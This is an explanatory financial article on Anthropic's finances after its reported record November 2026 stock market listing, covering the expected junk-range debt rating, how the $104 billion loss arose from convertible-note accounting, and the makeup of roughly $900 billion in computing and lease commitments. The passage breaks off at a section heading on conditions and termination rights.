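# Anthropic's debt after its stock market listing: $900 billion of commitments and an expected junk rating

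## What was reported in November 2026

In late November 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers of large bond funds expected the debt of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, to receive a credit rating in the BB range. A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt in full and on time. BB is below investment grade, and investors call such ratings speculative or junk. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record.

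The article was online by the evening of Sunday 22 November in New York. Seyfferth (2026), in *Anthropic-Schulden*, summarised it for German readers at 4:19 a.m. Central European Time on Monday, which was 10:19 p.m. on Sunday in New York. Other accounts, such as Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026), date the article to Monday 23 November.

The junk rating the Journal described was a forecast by people who might buy the debt. Moody's, Standard and Poor's, and Fitch, the three large agencies whose ratings most investment rules refer to, had not published a rating of Anthropic when the article appeared, though a smaller agency had given the company BB+ in June. The potential buyers' forecast carries some weight because it affects the interest they will ask for before any agency has decided. They also have a reason to sound cautious, because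 lenders who expect a weak rating can demand more interest. One of them, Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management, asked the Journal how anyone could correctly price a company with $900 billion of spending commitments.

The investment firm Blackstone was the lead investor in a $63 billion deal to finance chips for Anthropic. At the end of October it had already told other investors in the deal to expect a rating in the upper part of the junk range, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“黑色星期五”的导火索* (2026).

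Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. Its customers include individual subscribers and companies that build Claude into their own products. Training a new model uses a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and every answer to a customer uses more chip time, so the company cannot sell much more of Claude without more computing capacity.

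Anthropic's sales have grown very fast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025 and $11.5 billion for a single quarter of 2026. The chips needed to support this growth cost more than the revenue brings in. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, the research group Epoch AI describes one deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to supply Anthropic with Google chips drawing more than a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Semafor, writing before the listing, put Anthropic's planned purchases of chips from Google and Broadcom at $200 billion and observed that the company would have to borrow to pay for them, which explains the interest in its credit rating.

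### The share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it first proposed. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The shares rose on their first day and fell 8.5% on their second.

Published totals for the money raised run from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion. All are correct, but they differ in what they include. In its pricing announcement, Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. It also gave the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, a 30-day option to buy another 147 million at the same price. Such options are routine and let the banks sell extra shares if demand is strong.

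The banks used the whole option at once. The sale closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold for $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of those shares and kept the proceeds, about $2.0 billion. Anthropic received the other $91.6 billion, before paying the banks' fees and other expenses.

The rest came from a private placement, a sale of shares directly to chosen buyers outside the public offer. Seven technology companies bought $26.0 billion of shares this way, also at $83: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Some of them supply Anthropic with chips, so Anthropic may well use part of the money to pay them.

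| What the total counts | Shares (millions) | Amount at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic public offer | 980 | $81.3 billion |
| Public offer with the underwriters' option | 1,127 | $93.5 billion |
| Basic public offer and private placement | 1,293 | $107.3 billion |
| Public offer with the option, and private placement | 1,440 | $119.5 billion |
| Anthropic's own share of all this, before fees | 1,417 | $117.6 billion |

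The reported figures differ mostly because the articles were published on different dates. The Business Times wrote before the banks had used their option, so it gave $81.3 billion for the public offer and $107.3 billion for the whole deal. Radar Digital wrote after the closing and gave $119.5 billion. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) still used $81.3 billion on 23 November. That figure is correct for the basic offer but lower than what investors had paid by then.

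Anthropic's stock market debut was the largest on record, with or without the underwriters' option, as long as it is compared with earlier debuts on the same basis. It came to $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion with the option. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the previous largest debut, that of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in June 2026, at $75.0 billion, or $86.25 billion with the option.

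### Ratings and yields

Standard and Poor's and Fitch both grade borrowers, from best to worst, as AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C and D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades into three steps, so BB+ is slightly better than BB, which is slightly better than BB-. Moody's uses different labels for the same steps. Its Baa3 corresponds to BBB-, and its Ba1 to BB+.

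A rating of BBB- or higher is investment grade, and a rating of BB+ or lower is speculative grade. BBB- and BB+ are only one step apart, and the rating agencies do not suppose that a borrower suddenly becomes unsafe between them. The step matters because other institutions have attached rules to it. Many insurers and pension funds, for example, are allowed to hold little or no speculative-grade debt.

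The BB range in the Journal's report therefore means the three steps just below investment grade. "Junk" is misleading if it suggests a company close to bankruptcy. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026), BB+ marks a borrower as speculative but not distressed.

Lenders respond to a weaker rating by asking for a higher yield, which is the yearly return on a debt at the price they pay for it. For example, a bond might repay $100 in a year, plus $6 of interest. An investor who buys it for $100 earns 6%. If investors then begin to doubt the company and will pay only $95, a new buyer still expects $106 at the end of the year. That is a gain of $11 on $95, so the yield has risen to 11.6%. The company's payments on the old bond stay the same, but to borrow again it will have to offer close to 11.6%, since nobody will lend to it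 at 6% when the old bond yields nearly twice as much.

Debt tied to Anthropic already shows a gap of this kind. 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* describes a $35 billion financing of chips for the company's use. The senior debt, which is repaid first in a default and guaranteed by Broadcom, pays 5.75%. About $4.4 billion of junior debt, which is repaid later and exposes its holders directly to Anthropic, yields about 8.5%. The difference is about $27.5 million a year for each billion dollars of debt. Some of it compensates junior holders for being repaid later, so not all of it reflects Anthropic's own credit.

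### Why shareholders and lenders can disagree

Investors can pay a record sum for a company's shares while others expect its debt to be rated junk, because shareholders and lenders are buying different things. Someone who bought an Anthropic share for $83 owns a small part of the company, which never has to return the money. If the company doubles in value, so does the share, and if the company fails, the share is probably worthless. A lender is promised fixed payments instead. In a bankruptcy, lenders have a claim on what is left before shareholders get anything, but in good years they receive only their interest.

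An invented example shows how differently shareholders and lenders can judge the same company. The company has an 80% chance of tripling in value over the next year and a 20% chance of collapsing with nothing left. These are not estimates for Anthropic, whose chance of sudden collapse is surely far lower. On average, $100 of the company's shares will turn into $240, and plenty of investors would take that bet. A lender who offers the company $100 for a year at 6% gets back $106 in four cases out of five and nothing in the fifth, which averages about $85. To break even, the lender would need to charge 25%. Both investors agree about the odds, but the lender can earn no more than the interest however well the company does, and so mostly has to worry about a collapse.

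The share sale helps lenders because it brought Anthropic up to $117.6 billion that it never has to repay and can use to pay its bills, including interest. But the bond fund managers already knew about the sale, which closed on 20 November, before the Journal published their forecast. The new money alone is therefore no reason to think their forecast was too pessimistic.

### The three figures behind the report

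Coverage of Anthropic's finances repeatedly cites a loss of $104 billion, commitments of $900 billion and, less often, debt of $6.2 billion. The loss is an accounting result, the commitments are a total of future contracts, and the debt is money borrowed, though readers can easily mistake the three figures for measures of the same problem.

The $104 billion is Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of about $33 billion. Sirois (2026), in *Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss*, calculates it from the company's accumulated deficit, the running total of its losses, which grew from $52.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $156.2 billion at the end of September. Sirois owns Anthropic shares and argues for buying them, but this does not affect the calculation. An accounting loss does not always mean that cash has left the company. Much of the first-half loss came from a rise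 in the recorded value of debt that its holders can convert into shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026).

The $900 billion consists of contracts, mostly to buy or lease computing in future years. The final version of Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company and its finances to buyers of its shares, gives a total of $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. Articles from October tend to give a lower number. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the version filed on 26 October, gives roughly $800 billion for computing and adds that the company will need more.

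Only the $6.2 billion, a figure from 30 June, is money that Anthropic had borrowed. 中财网's *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (2026) reports that Anthropic owed all of it to Amazon as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. But 许 writes that the company had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June, presumably leaving out notes that were likely to become shares. On either count, the borrowing was less than 1% of the commitments.

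A commitment is not the same as a debt. For example, a baker who signs a twenty-year lease on a shop at $50,000 a year has committed to paying $1 million, but she has not borrowed it. She pays for the shop each year as she uses it, ideally with money from the bread she sells there. If she also borrows $20,000 from a bank to buy an oven, her debt is $20,000.

International Business Times reported that bond investors were worried about the size of Anthropic's spending commitments and whether the business could generate enough cash to meet them. Anthropic has to pay for those commitments out of the same cash it uses to repay its debt. Without them, a company with $6.2 billion of debt and well over $100 billion of new money from shareholders would look like a safe borrower.

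## Why Anthropic lost $104 billion on $33 billion of revenue

Almost all of Anthropic's $104 billion loss from January to September 2026 came from a rise in the recorded value of notes it had sold to Amazon. Its operating loss was only about $1.3 billion, and its operations brought in more cash than they used.

The results come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the SEC on 2 November. The accounts it had published a week earlier ran only to the end of June. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the newer figures are unaudited. This is normal for accounts that cover part of a year.

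The table goes from revenue to net loss. Rijo gives the first-half revenue, operating loss and net loss, and the research firm Sacra gives most of the figures for the third quarter and the nine months. The remaining figures come from subtraction.

| $ millions | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,286 | 16,956 | 33,242 |
| Computing and infrastructure | −8,945 | −9,863 | −18,808 |
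| Other operating costs | −8,034 | −7,660 | −15,694 |
| Operating loss | −693 | −567 | −1,260 |
| Fair-value charges | −72,388 | −21,936 | −94,324 |
| Everything else, net | −7,667 | −788 | −8,455 |
| Net loss | −80,748 | −23,291 | −104,039 |

The revenue figure is somewhat larger than what Anthropic keeps from its sales. Sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which take a fee, made up 48% of revenue in the first half. According to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026), which reports an interview with an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and the fee as a cost. In a hypothetical $100 sale where the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. Another company might report $80 of revenue and no cost, which gives the same operating result.

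Anthropic had $34.5 billion of operating costs and $33.2 billion of revenue, an operating loss of about 4% of revenue. More than half of the costs were for computing. The loss was small for a company whose revenue was 13 times that of a year earlier, and on its own it would probably have attracted little attention.

### How a note produces a loss

Suppose an investor lends a company $10 and receives a convertible note, which the investor can exchange for one share. As long as the share is worth less than $10, the investor will want the money back, and the company owes about $10. Once the share is worth $30, the investor will want the share instead, so the note is worth $30. A company that reports its notes at fair value (roughly, what a buyer would pay for them) then has to raise the liability from $10 to $30 and record a $20 loss.

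No cash leaves the company, which still has the $10 it borrowed. If the share price later falls to $25, the company records a $5 gain but receives no cash.

The other shareholders bear the cost. When the investor converts, the company issues a share worth $30 for which it received only $10, so everyone else owns a slightly smaller part of the business than if the company had raised that $10 by selling shares at the market price. Lenders have much less reason to mind, because conversion turns a debt into shares and leaves one fewer creditor to repay.

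Anthropic's notes work the same way on a far larger scale. Amazon lent $6.2 billion through notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each, according to the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). By 30 September Anthropic carried the notes at $130.5 billion, 21 times what Amazon had lent, or about $70.91 a share.

Anthropic attributed the $94.3 billion charge to "increases in our enterprise valuation", as quoted in *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The loss was so large because investors' valuation of the company rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May.

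The charge is also an estimate. The shares had no market price before the listing, so Anthropic and Amazon each had to judge what the notes were worth. Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion on the same date. If Anthropic had used Amazon's figure, its loss for the nine months would have been nearer $120 billion, but its bank balance would have been the same. Amazon's valuation had also risen steeply. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion in an April filing, though Amazon invested more money in the company after that, so revaluation may not explain the whole increase.

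Other AI companies have reported losses of this kind. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest competitor, had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to another instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revaluing convertible instruments explains most of the difference between the two losses. Without the accounting charges, Anthropic's result looks nearly balanced, but OpenAI's operating loss was still larger than its revenue.

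### The notes after the listing

In late October, Mowshowitz dismissed the charge, arguing that the notes were "already de facto converted". Economically, this is close to right. At $83 a share, the notes entitle Amazon to $152.8 billion of stock, so Amazon is very unlikely to ask for its $6.2 billion back instead.

However, only about 16% of the notes converted at the listing, into 293 million shares. The prospectus calls the other 84% rollover notes. A 12% cap on Amazon's ownership limits how much it can convert at any one time, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. The rollover notes will convert at the end of each quarter as far as the cap allows, and Anthropic must repay in cash any still outstanding when they fall due.

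Anthropic will therefore keep reporting gains and losses on them, now based on its public share price. At $83, the full claim was worth $22.3 billion more than Anthropic's September valuation. If the shares end the year near that price, the fourth quarter will show another charge of about that size. Each $1 change in the year-end share price changes the result by roughly $1.5 billion. A fall to $60 would produce a gain of more than $10 billion, so Anthropic could report a large net profit in a quarter when its investors had become much more worried about it. This makes its net result, including the $104 billion loss, a misleading measure of its ability to repay its debts.

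### The other $8.5 billion

The operating loss and the fair-value charges total $95.6 billion, which leaves $8.5 billion of the net loss to explain. Most of that arose in the first half of the year. *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article by a former Goldman Sachs employee, reports $8.8 billion of other expense in those six months. This expense also came from fair-value accounting, on note purchase agreements.

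This type of agreement sets in advance the terms on which an investor can buy a company's notes. If the company becomes more valuable before the purchase, those terms become a bargain for the investor, and the company generally has to record the value of that bargain as a cost, though again it pays out no cash.

The $8.8 billion is about $1.1 billion more than the first half's unexplained amount, so some income must have offset part of it. That income was probably interest, since Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments by the end of June. The third quarter's remaining $0.8 billion is unexplained. If Parekh is right, changes in the value of financing instruments account for about $103 billion of the $104 billion loss.

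### From a profit to a loss in one quarter

The operating result is a better guide to the business than the $104 billion loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, which was slower growth than before. Computing costs rose by $4.3 billion and other operating costs by $2.6 billion. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity.

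The donation charges involved no cash. Anthropic appears to match the gifts with its own shares, because Cape Fear Advisors found that the prospectus lists shares owed under the programme among those still to be issued. As with the notes, the other shareholders bear the cost. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

Short-term computing differs because Anthropic has to pay for it in cash. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it a $5 billion charge that the company took because demand was higher than expected. The $5 billion was the full price of computing that Anthropic used, not a one-off penalty as the word "charge" suggests, and the company would have had to pay most of it at long-term prices too.

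The extra cost comes from buying late. Deutscher writes that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A company that needs chips next month has to take what is available. Anthropic says this short-notice capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts but does not say how much more.

If the same computing had cost 12% less under long-term contracts, Anthropic would have saved $600 million, enough to eliminate the operating loss. If it had cost a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion. "Significantly more" presumably means more than 12%, so either of Anthropic's two explanations is enough by itself to account for the operating loss.

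Anthropic has not named the seller. SpaceX, which also rents out computing capacity, reported $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter from a company it calls Customer B, and Bloomberg reported in October that Customer B is Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two amounts but notes that neither company's filing connects them. If the match is correct, the cost has further to rise, because the two SpaceX agreements come to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Neither side can leave the agreements before early 2027, when the initial periods end and either side can give 90 days' notice.

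Anthropic intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centres come into use. This would improve the operating result but could increase the risk to lenders. If customers leave, Anthropic can give up the expensive short-term computing on 90 days' notice, but it would still owe much of the bill for capacity contracted over many years.

### Cash from operations

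Operating cash flow is the cash a company receives from customers and smaller sources such as interest, minus the cash it pays to run the business. Anthropic's was $3.9 billion in the first half, its first positive half-year, and $2.6 billion in the third quarter. The nine-month total was about $6.6 billion, compared with an outflow of about $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

A company can have an operating loss and still take in cash because some of its costs are not paid in cash. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, and their value is a cost in the accounts. The donation charges work the same way. Anthropic publishes an adjusted operating income that leaves out both. This was $1.6 billion in the first half and $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or about $4.1 billion over the nine months, compared with an operating loss of $1.3 billion. The difference of about $5.4 billion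 is the part of operating costs that was shares rather than cash.

That leaves roughly $2.5 billion of the operating cash flow to explain. Some of it is probably interest on Anthropic's large cash balance. Timing may explain much of the rest. If a customer pays $1,200 in September for a year of Claude, Anthropic has all $1,200 at the end of the month but can count only $100 as revenue, because it still owes eleven months of service. Similarly, if Anthropic pays a supplier's September bill in November, it records the cost in the third quarter but doesn't spend the cash until the fourth.

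Cash gained through timing is less dependable than cash earned as profit because the gains shrink when growth slows. A fast-growing company collects more and more in advance and has more and more unpaid bills, and both increases add to its cash.

### Whether Anthropic is profitable

Five days before the third-quarter accounts came out, Mowshowitz wrote in his summary of the October filing that "Anthropic is profitable". His evidence was the first half's operating cash flow of $3.9 billion and the point about the notes.

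Excluding all charges on the notes, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half. It was profitable only in the second quarter. It was reasonable to hope that this was the start of a trend, but the third quarter ended that hope for the time being.

Mowshowitz's reading holds on the measure he cited. Operating cash flow was positive again in the third quarter, and adjusted operating income rose by about $300 million from the second. But both fell relative to revenue. Operating cash flow went from 24% of revenue in the first half to 16% in the third quarter, and the adjusted operating margin went from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the drop in margin largely to the short-term computing.

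Anthropic's operations generate cash, but the company is profitable only if one ignores the cost to shareholders of the shares it gives to employees and charities. Anthropic is more cautious than Mowshowitz. In the risk section of its October filing, it expects that "our losses will continue" as it invests in growth (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

### What a lender would look at

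A lender can worry less than a shareholder about pay in shares, because it uses no cash that could go towards interest. Adjusted operating income therefore deserves some weight, but not too much, since employees accept shares in place of salary only while they expect the shares to do well. If the share price fell a long way, Anthropic might have to pay more of its staff costs in cash, probably when cash was harder to raise.

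Free cash flow is a more useful measure for a lender because it shows what is left for interest and repayments. It is operating cash flow minus spending on buildings and equipment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that it was about $3.45 billion in the first half. Spending on buildings and equipment was only $482 million because Anthropic mostly rented its computing from companies that had bought the chips.

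These measures can be checked against Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, which were $131.7 billion at the end of June, according to Parekh, and $131.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sirois. Operations brought in $2.6 billion that quarter, so about $2.5 billion went out in other ways, perhaps on equipment or longer-term investments. Anthropic covered its spending over the summer but added little to its cash from its own business. Almost all of the balance came from investors, who had put in $141.1 billion by the end of June.

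Shareholders' equity, a company's assets minus its liabilities, is less helpful here than usual. Sirois reports that Anthropic's equity rose from minus $127.6 billion at the end of June to plus $7.6 billion at the end of September. The company made a net loss of $23.3 billion in those three months, so the improvement must have come from new shares or a change in how the accounts classify existing ones. A lender put off by Anthropic's negative equity in June would have had little more reason to trust it in September.

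Past free cash flow may also make the company's finances look stronger than they are. Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate, which Tully describes as a new and much more expensive approach. Equipment spending will take a larger share of operating cash flow as a result. Anthropic has also agreed to lease chips through Broadcom for five years at a time. Under US accounting rules, when a lease closely resembles a purchase, most of each payment counts as repayment of financing and does not reduce operating cash flow. If Anthropic's chip leases are of this kind, a lender will have to subtract those payments separately to see how much cash is left.

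## What the $900 billion of commitments contains

The $900.9 billion of commitments in Anthropic's prospectus covers the chip leases through Broadcom, cloud computing, buildings and power. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and roughly half of the total falls due after 2030.

### Purchases, leases and debt

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a minimum amount of something in future years. Anthropic's largest purchase commitments are with cloud companies, which own the chips, run the data centres and charge for computing. A lease commitment is a promise to rent a particular asset, such as a building or a set of chips, for a fixed period.

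Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, which means the buyer owes a minimum payment even if it uses less. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay the difference, called a true-up, if it spends less than the minimum. For example, a company that has promised to spend at least $100 million but uses only $70 million of computing pays $70 million plus a $30 million true-up. If it uses $130 million, it pays $130 million. A company may well spend more than its minimum.

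Suppliers want these terms because they have to build before they can sell. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares Anthropic to a chain of shops that signs a long lease in a mall that hasn't been built yet. The developer uses the lease to get a construction loan from a bank. Anthropic accepts the terms because it has repeatedly run short of computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in.

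Like the baker's lease, a contract of this kind is not a debt when the company signs it. The supplier still has to deliver the computing, and the customer generally owes nothing for computing that never arrives. Companies therefore describe such contracts in the notes to their accounts, not as liabilities. Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

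When a lease of more than a year on a building or machine begins, US accounting rules require the company to record a liability for the rent it still owes, reduced somewhat because the payments are due in the future. Lenders commonly add this liability to a company's borrowing when they judge how much it owes. By 30 June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub, and they begin between 2026 and 2028. Most of the $900.9 billion is not debt, but a good part of it will look more like debt by the end of 2028.

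A contract matters to lenders even if it never becomes a liability, because take-or-pay suppliers and bondholders both expect to be paid in a bad year. In a US bankruptcy, Anthropic could abandon its contracts, but the suppliers' claims for compensation would then compete with the claims of unsecured lenders.

### How the total reached $900.9 billion

Most of these contracts are recent. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, about $105 billion in total.

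In October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* saw a draft of the prospectus. According to Parekh, the draft listed about $450 billion of cloud contracts and more than $160 billion of leases for Google chips through Broadcom. Deals still under negotiation could add as much as $150 billion, which produced the widely repeated figure of $750 billion.

Anthropic left the total blank in its public filing of 26 October. It listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June, plus about $245 billion from agreements it had signed or changed since. These add up to about $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the amounts overlap. Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion for the same filing is sensible.

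Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, got a much lower total from the same document, between $542 billion and $567 billion. She added $417 billion of signed contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for further computing between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its own total. Her article dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic's commitments were about a quarter of that then, so the figure probably includes contracts signed later.

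Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with $895.4 billion, which covers contracts in place on 30 September and others it signed later. Some of the increase over the earlier estimates was new business. Rijo notes that the minimum for Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week, and Microsoft's minimum rose from $31 billion in the October draft to $44.9 billion in the November filing. Together, these changes add only about $21 billion. Most of the difference between $800 billion and $895.4 billion probably exists because Anthropic could count all of its contracts, while outsiders had to combine partial figures.

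The last increase came in an amendment of 10 November, which raised the total by $5.5 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It is not clear which contracts account for the change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, the day before the company priced its shares, and the final prospectus still gives $900.9 billion.

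### When the payments fall due

The table compares the two versions of the schedule. The amounts for the second and third periods come from subtraction.

| $ billions | 2 November | Final prospectus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70.7 | +0.9 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 380.9 | +3.2 |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | 447.9 | 449.3 | +1.4 |
| Total | 895.4 | 900.9 | +5.5 |

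The $451.6 billion given for the period to the end of 2030 almost certainly includes the $70.7 billion given for the first twelve months. Articles about the prospectus usually report both figures without saying whether they overlap, but EconoTimes describes the $451.6 billion as everything Anthropic expects to incur before 31 December 2030, without excluding the first twelve months.

*Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), an earlier EconoTimes article, reports that most of the longer-term commitments fall after 2030. This suggests that the figure for the period to 2030 includes the first year. In the 2 November schedule, $825.6 billion was due after the first year, and 54% of that falls after 2030 if the figure includes the first year, but only 46% if it does not.

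On this reading, the payments rise steeply and then fall. They total $70.7 billion in the first year, then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045. Several of the largest contracts run until 2033 or later, so payments will probably stay well above $30 billion in the early 2030s and fall well below it towards 2045.

Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management asked the Journal how to price a company that had committed to spend $900 billion "over the next two years", as Radar Digital quotes him. Anthropic's scheduled payments for that period are much smaller. It owes $70.7 billion in the first year, and if the second year matches the average for the rest of the decade, the two-year total is about $188 billion, a fifth of the amount he mentioned. The total may be lower, since payments are probably still climbing in the second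 year. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 is half of $900 billion and covers more than four years.

Manchuck may have misspoken or been misquoted. Radar Digital publishes in Portuguese and Spanish as well as English, so its wording could have been translated twice. A lender who believed the mistake would think Anthropic was about to run out of money, but even before the listing the company held cash and short-term investments worth nearly twice the first year's payments.

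### The suppliers

Most of the commitments are to eight suppliers for which the amounts are known. The figures come from different dates in autumn 2026, so their sum is approximate.

| Supplier | $ billions | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Five-year leases | Leases of equipment, mainly Google chips |
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | True-up if Anthropic spends less |
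| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | True-up; Anthropic can cancel only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel after a breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Six years | Depends on Nscale finding finance |
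| Lambda | 34.9 | Not known | Ends if Lambda does not secure a site |
| Akamai | 11.6 | Seven years | Not known |

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, a little under a third of the total. Sean spreads each one evenly over its contract and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. These are the firmest commitments because Anthropic owes the minimums even if it uses less computing, although it owes nothing until the capacity is ready.

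The Broadcom leases are the largest single item, at $161.2 billion according to *Anthropic's $895 Billion AI Gamble Could Become Wall Street's Next Debt Nightmare* (Duprey, 2026). Forlini puts the rent on Anthropic's five-year chip leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. If both figures describe the same leases, the difference of about $36 billion is probably interest. New equipment is less likely to explain it, because the October draft already contained more than $160 billion of Broadcom leases. Paying rent that includes this much interest is rather like repaying a loan, with outside investors providing the money for the chips.

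SpaceX's contract has changed most since Anthropic signed it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the terms through both companies' filings. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and after three months either side could leave with 90 days' notice. That would have cost at most $46.25 billion. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, at $3.1 billion a month. The right to leave now begins in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

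If Anthropic left both agreements at the first opportunity, it would be free of them by the end of May 2027. From October 2026 until then, it would pay at most about $25 billion, or eight months at the full rate. Allowing for what it had already paid, it would avoid roughly $90 billion of the $120.5 billion. However, SpaceX can leave on the same notice, so Anthropic cannot count on keeping the capacity.

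The $900.9 billion may not include the whole SpaceX amount. The technology analyst Nick Patience names SpaceX, with Google and Amazon, among the largest commitments in the filing, but a breakdown of the first year's payments by Cape Fear Advisors suggests that part of the SpaceX amount was left out. Of the $69.8 billion in the 2 November schedule, the firm assigns $45.8 billion to firm longer-term contracts with other suppliers and $4.3 billion to contracts that are conditional or can be terminated. The remaining $19.7 billion is less than the cost of a full year with SpaceX, which would be more than $31 billion. Anthropic may therefore have counted SpaceX payments only up to the earliest dates on which Anthropic could leave. In that case, staying with SpaceX would raise the first year's bill more than $11 billion above the published figure.

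Akamai's $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic is known only because Akamai disclosed it. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic never names Akamai in its prospectus, even though the order is very large for Akamai.

The eight contracts add up to about $649 billion, which leaves $252 billion for everything else. If the $900 billion total omits the later SpaceX payments, the remainder is closer to $350 billion. Some of it presumably goes to other chip and cloud companies, such as AMD, whose contract has no published value. Much of it must be for buildings and power. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts all end by April 2036, and a five-year lease that begins in 2028 ends in 2033, so payments in the 2040s must come from much longer contracts.

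Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements run for 20 years, with a price that rises every year. They include take-or-pay terms and require Anthropic to pay for fuel, with no cap on the cost. Some of the planned sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity, so a lasting rise in gas prices would push Anthropic's costs above what it now expects.

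These less familiar contracts probably explain most of the $384 billion difference between Anthropic's total and a September tally by The Information, a technology news site, which put the commitments at up to $517 billion. The prospectus was not yet public, so the site had to rely on deals that companies had announced or reporters had uncovered, and data centre leases attract less attention than a contract with Google or SpaceX. About $245 billion of the obligations in Anthropic's October filing also came from agreements it had made or amended after June, some of which must have come too late for the September tally.

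### Conditions and termination rights

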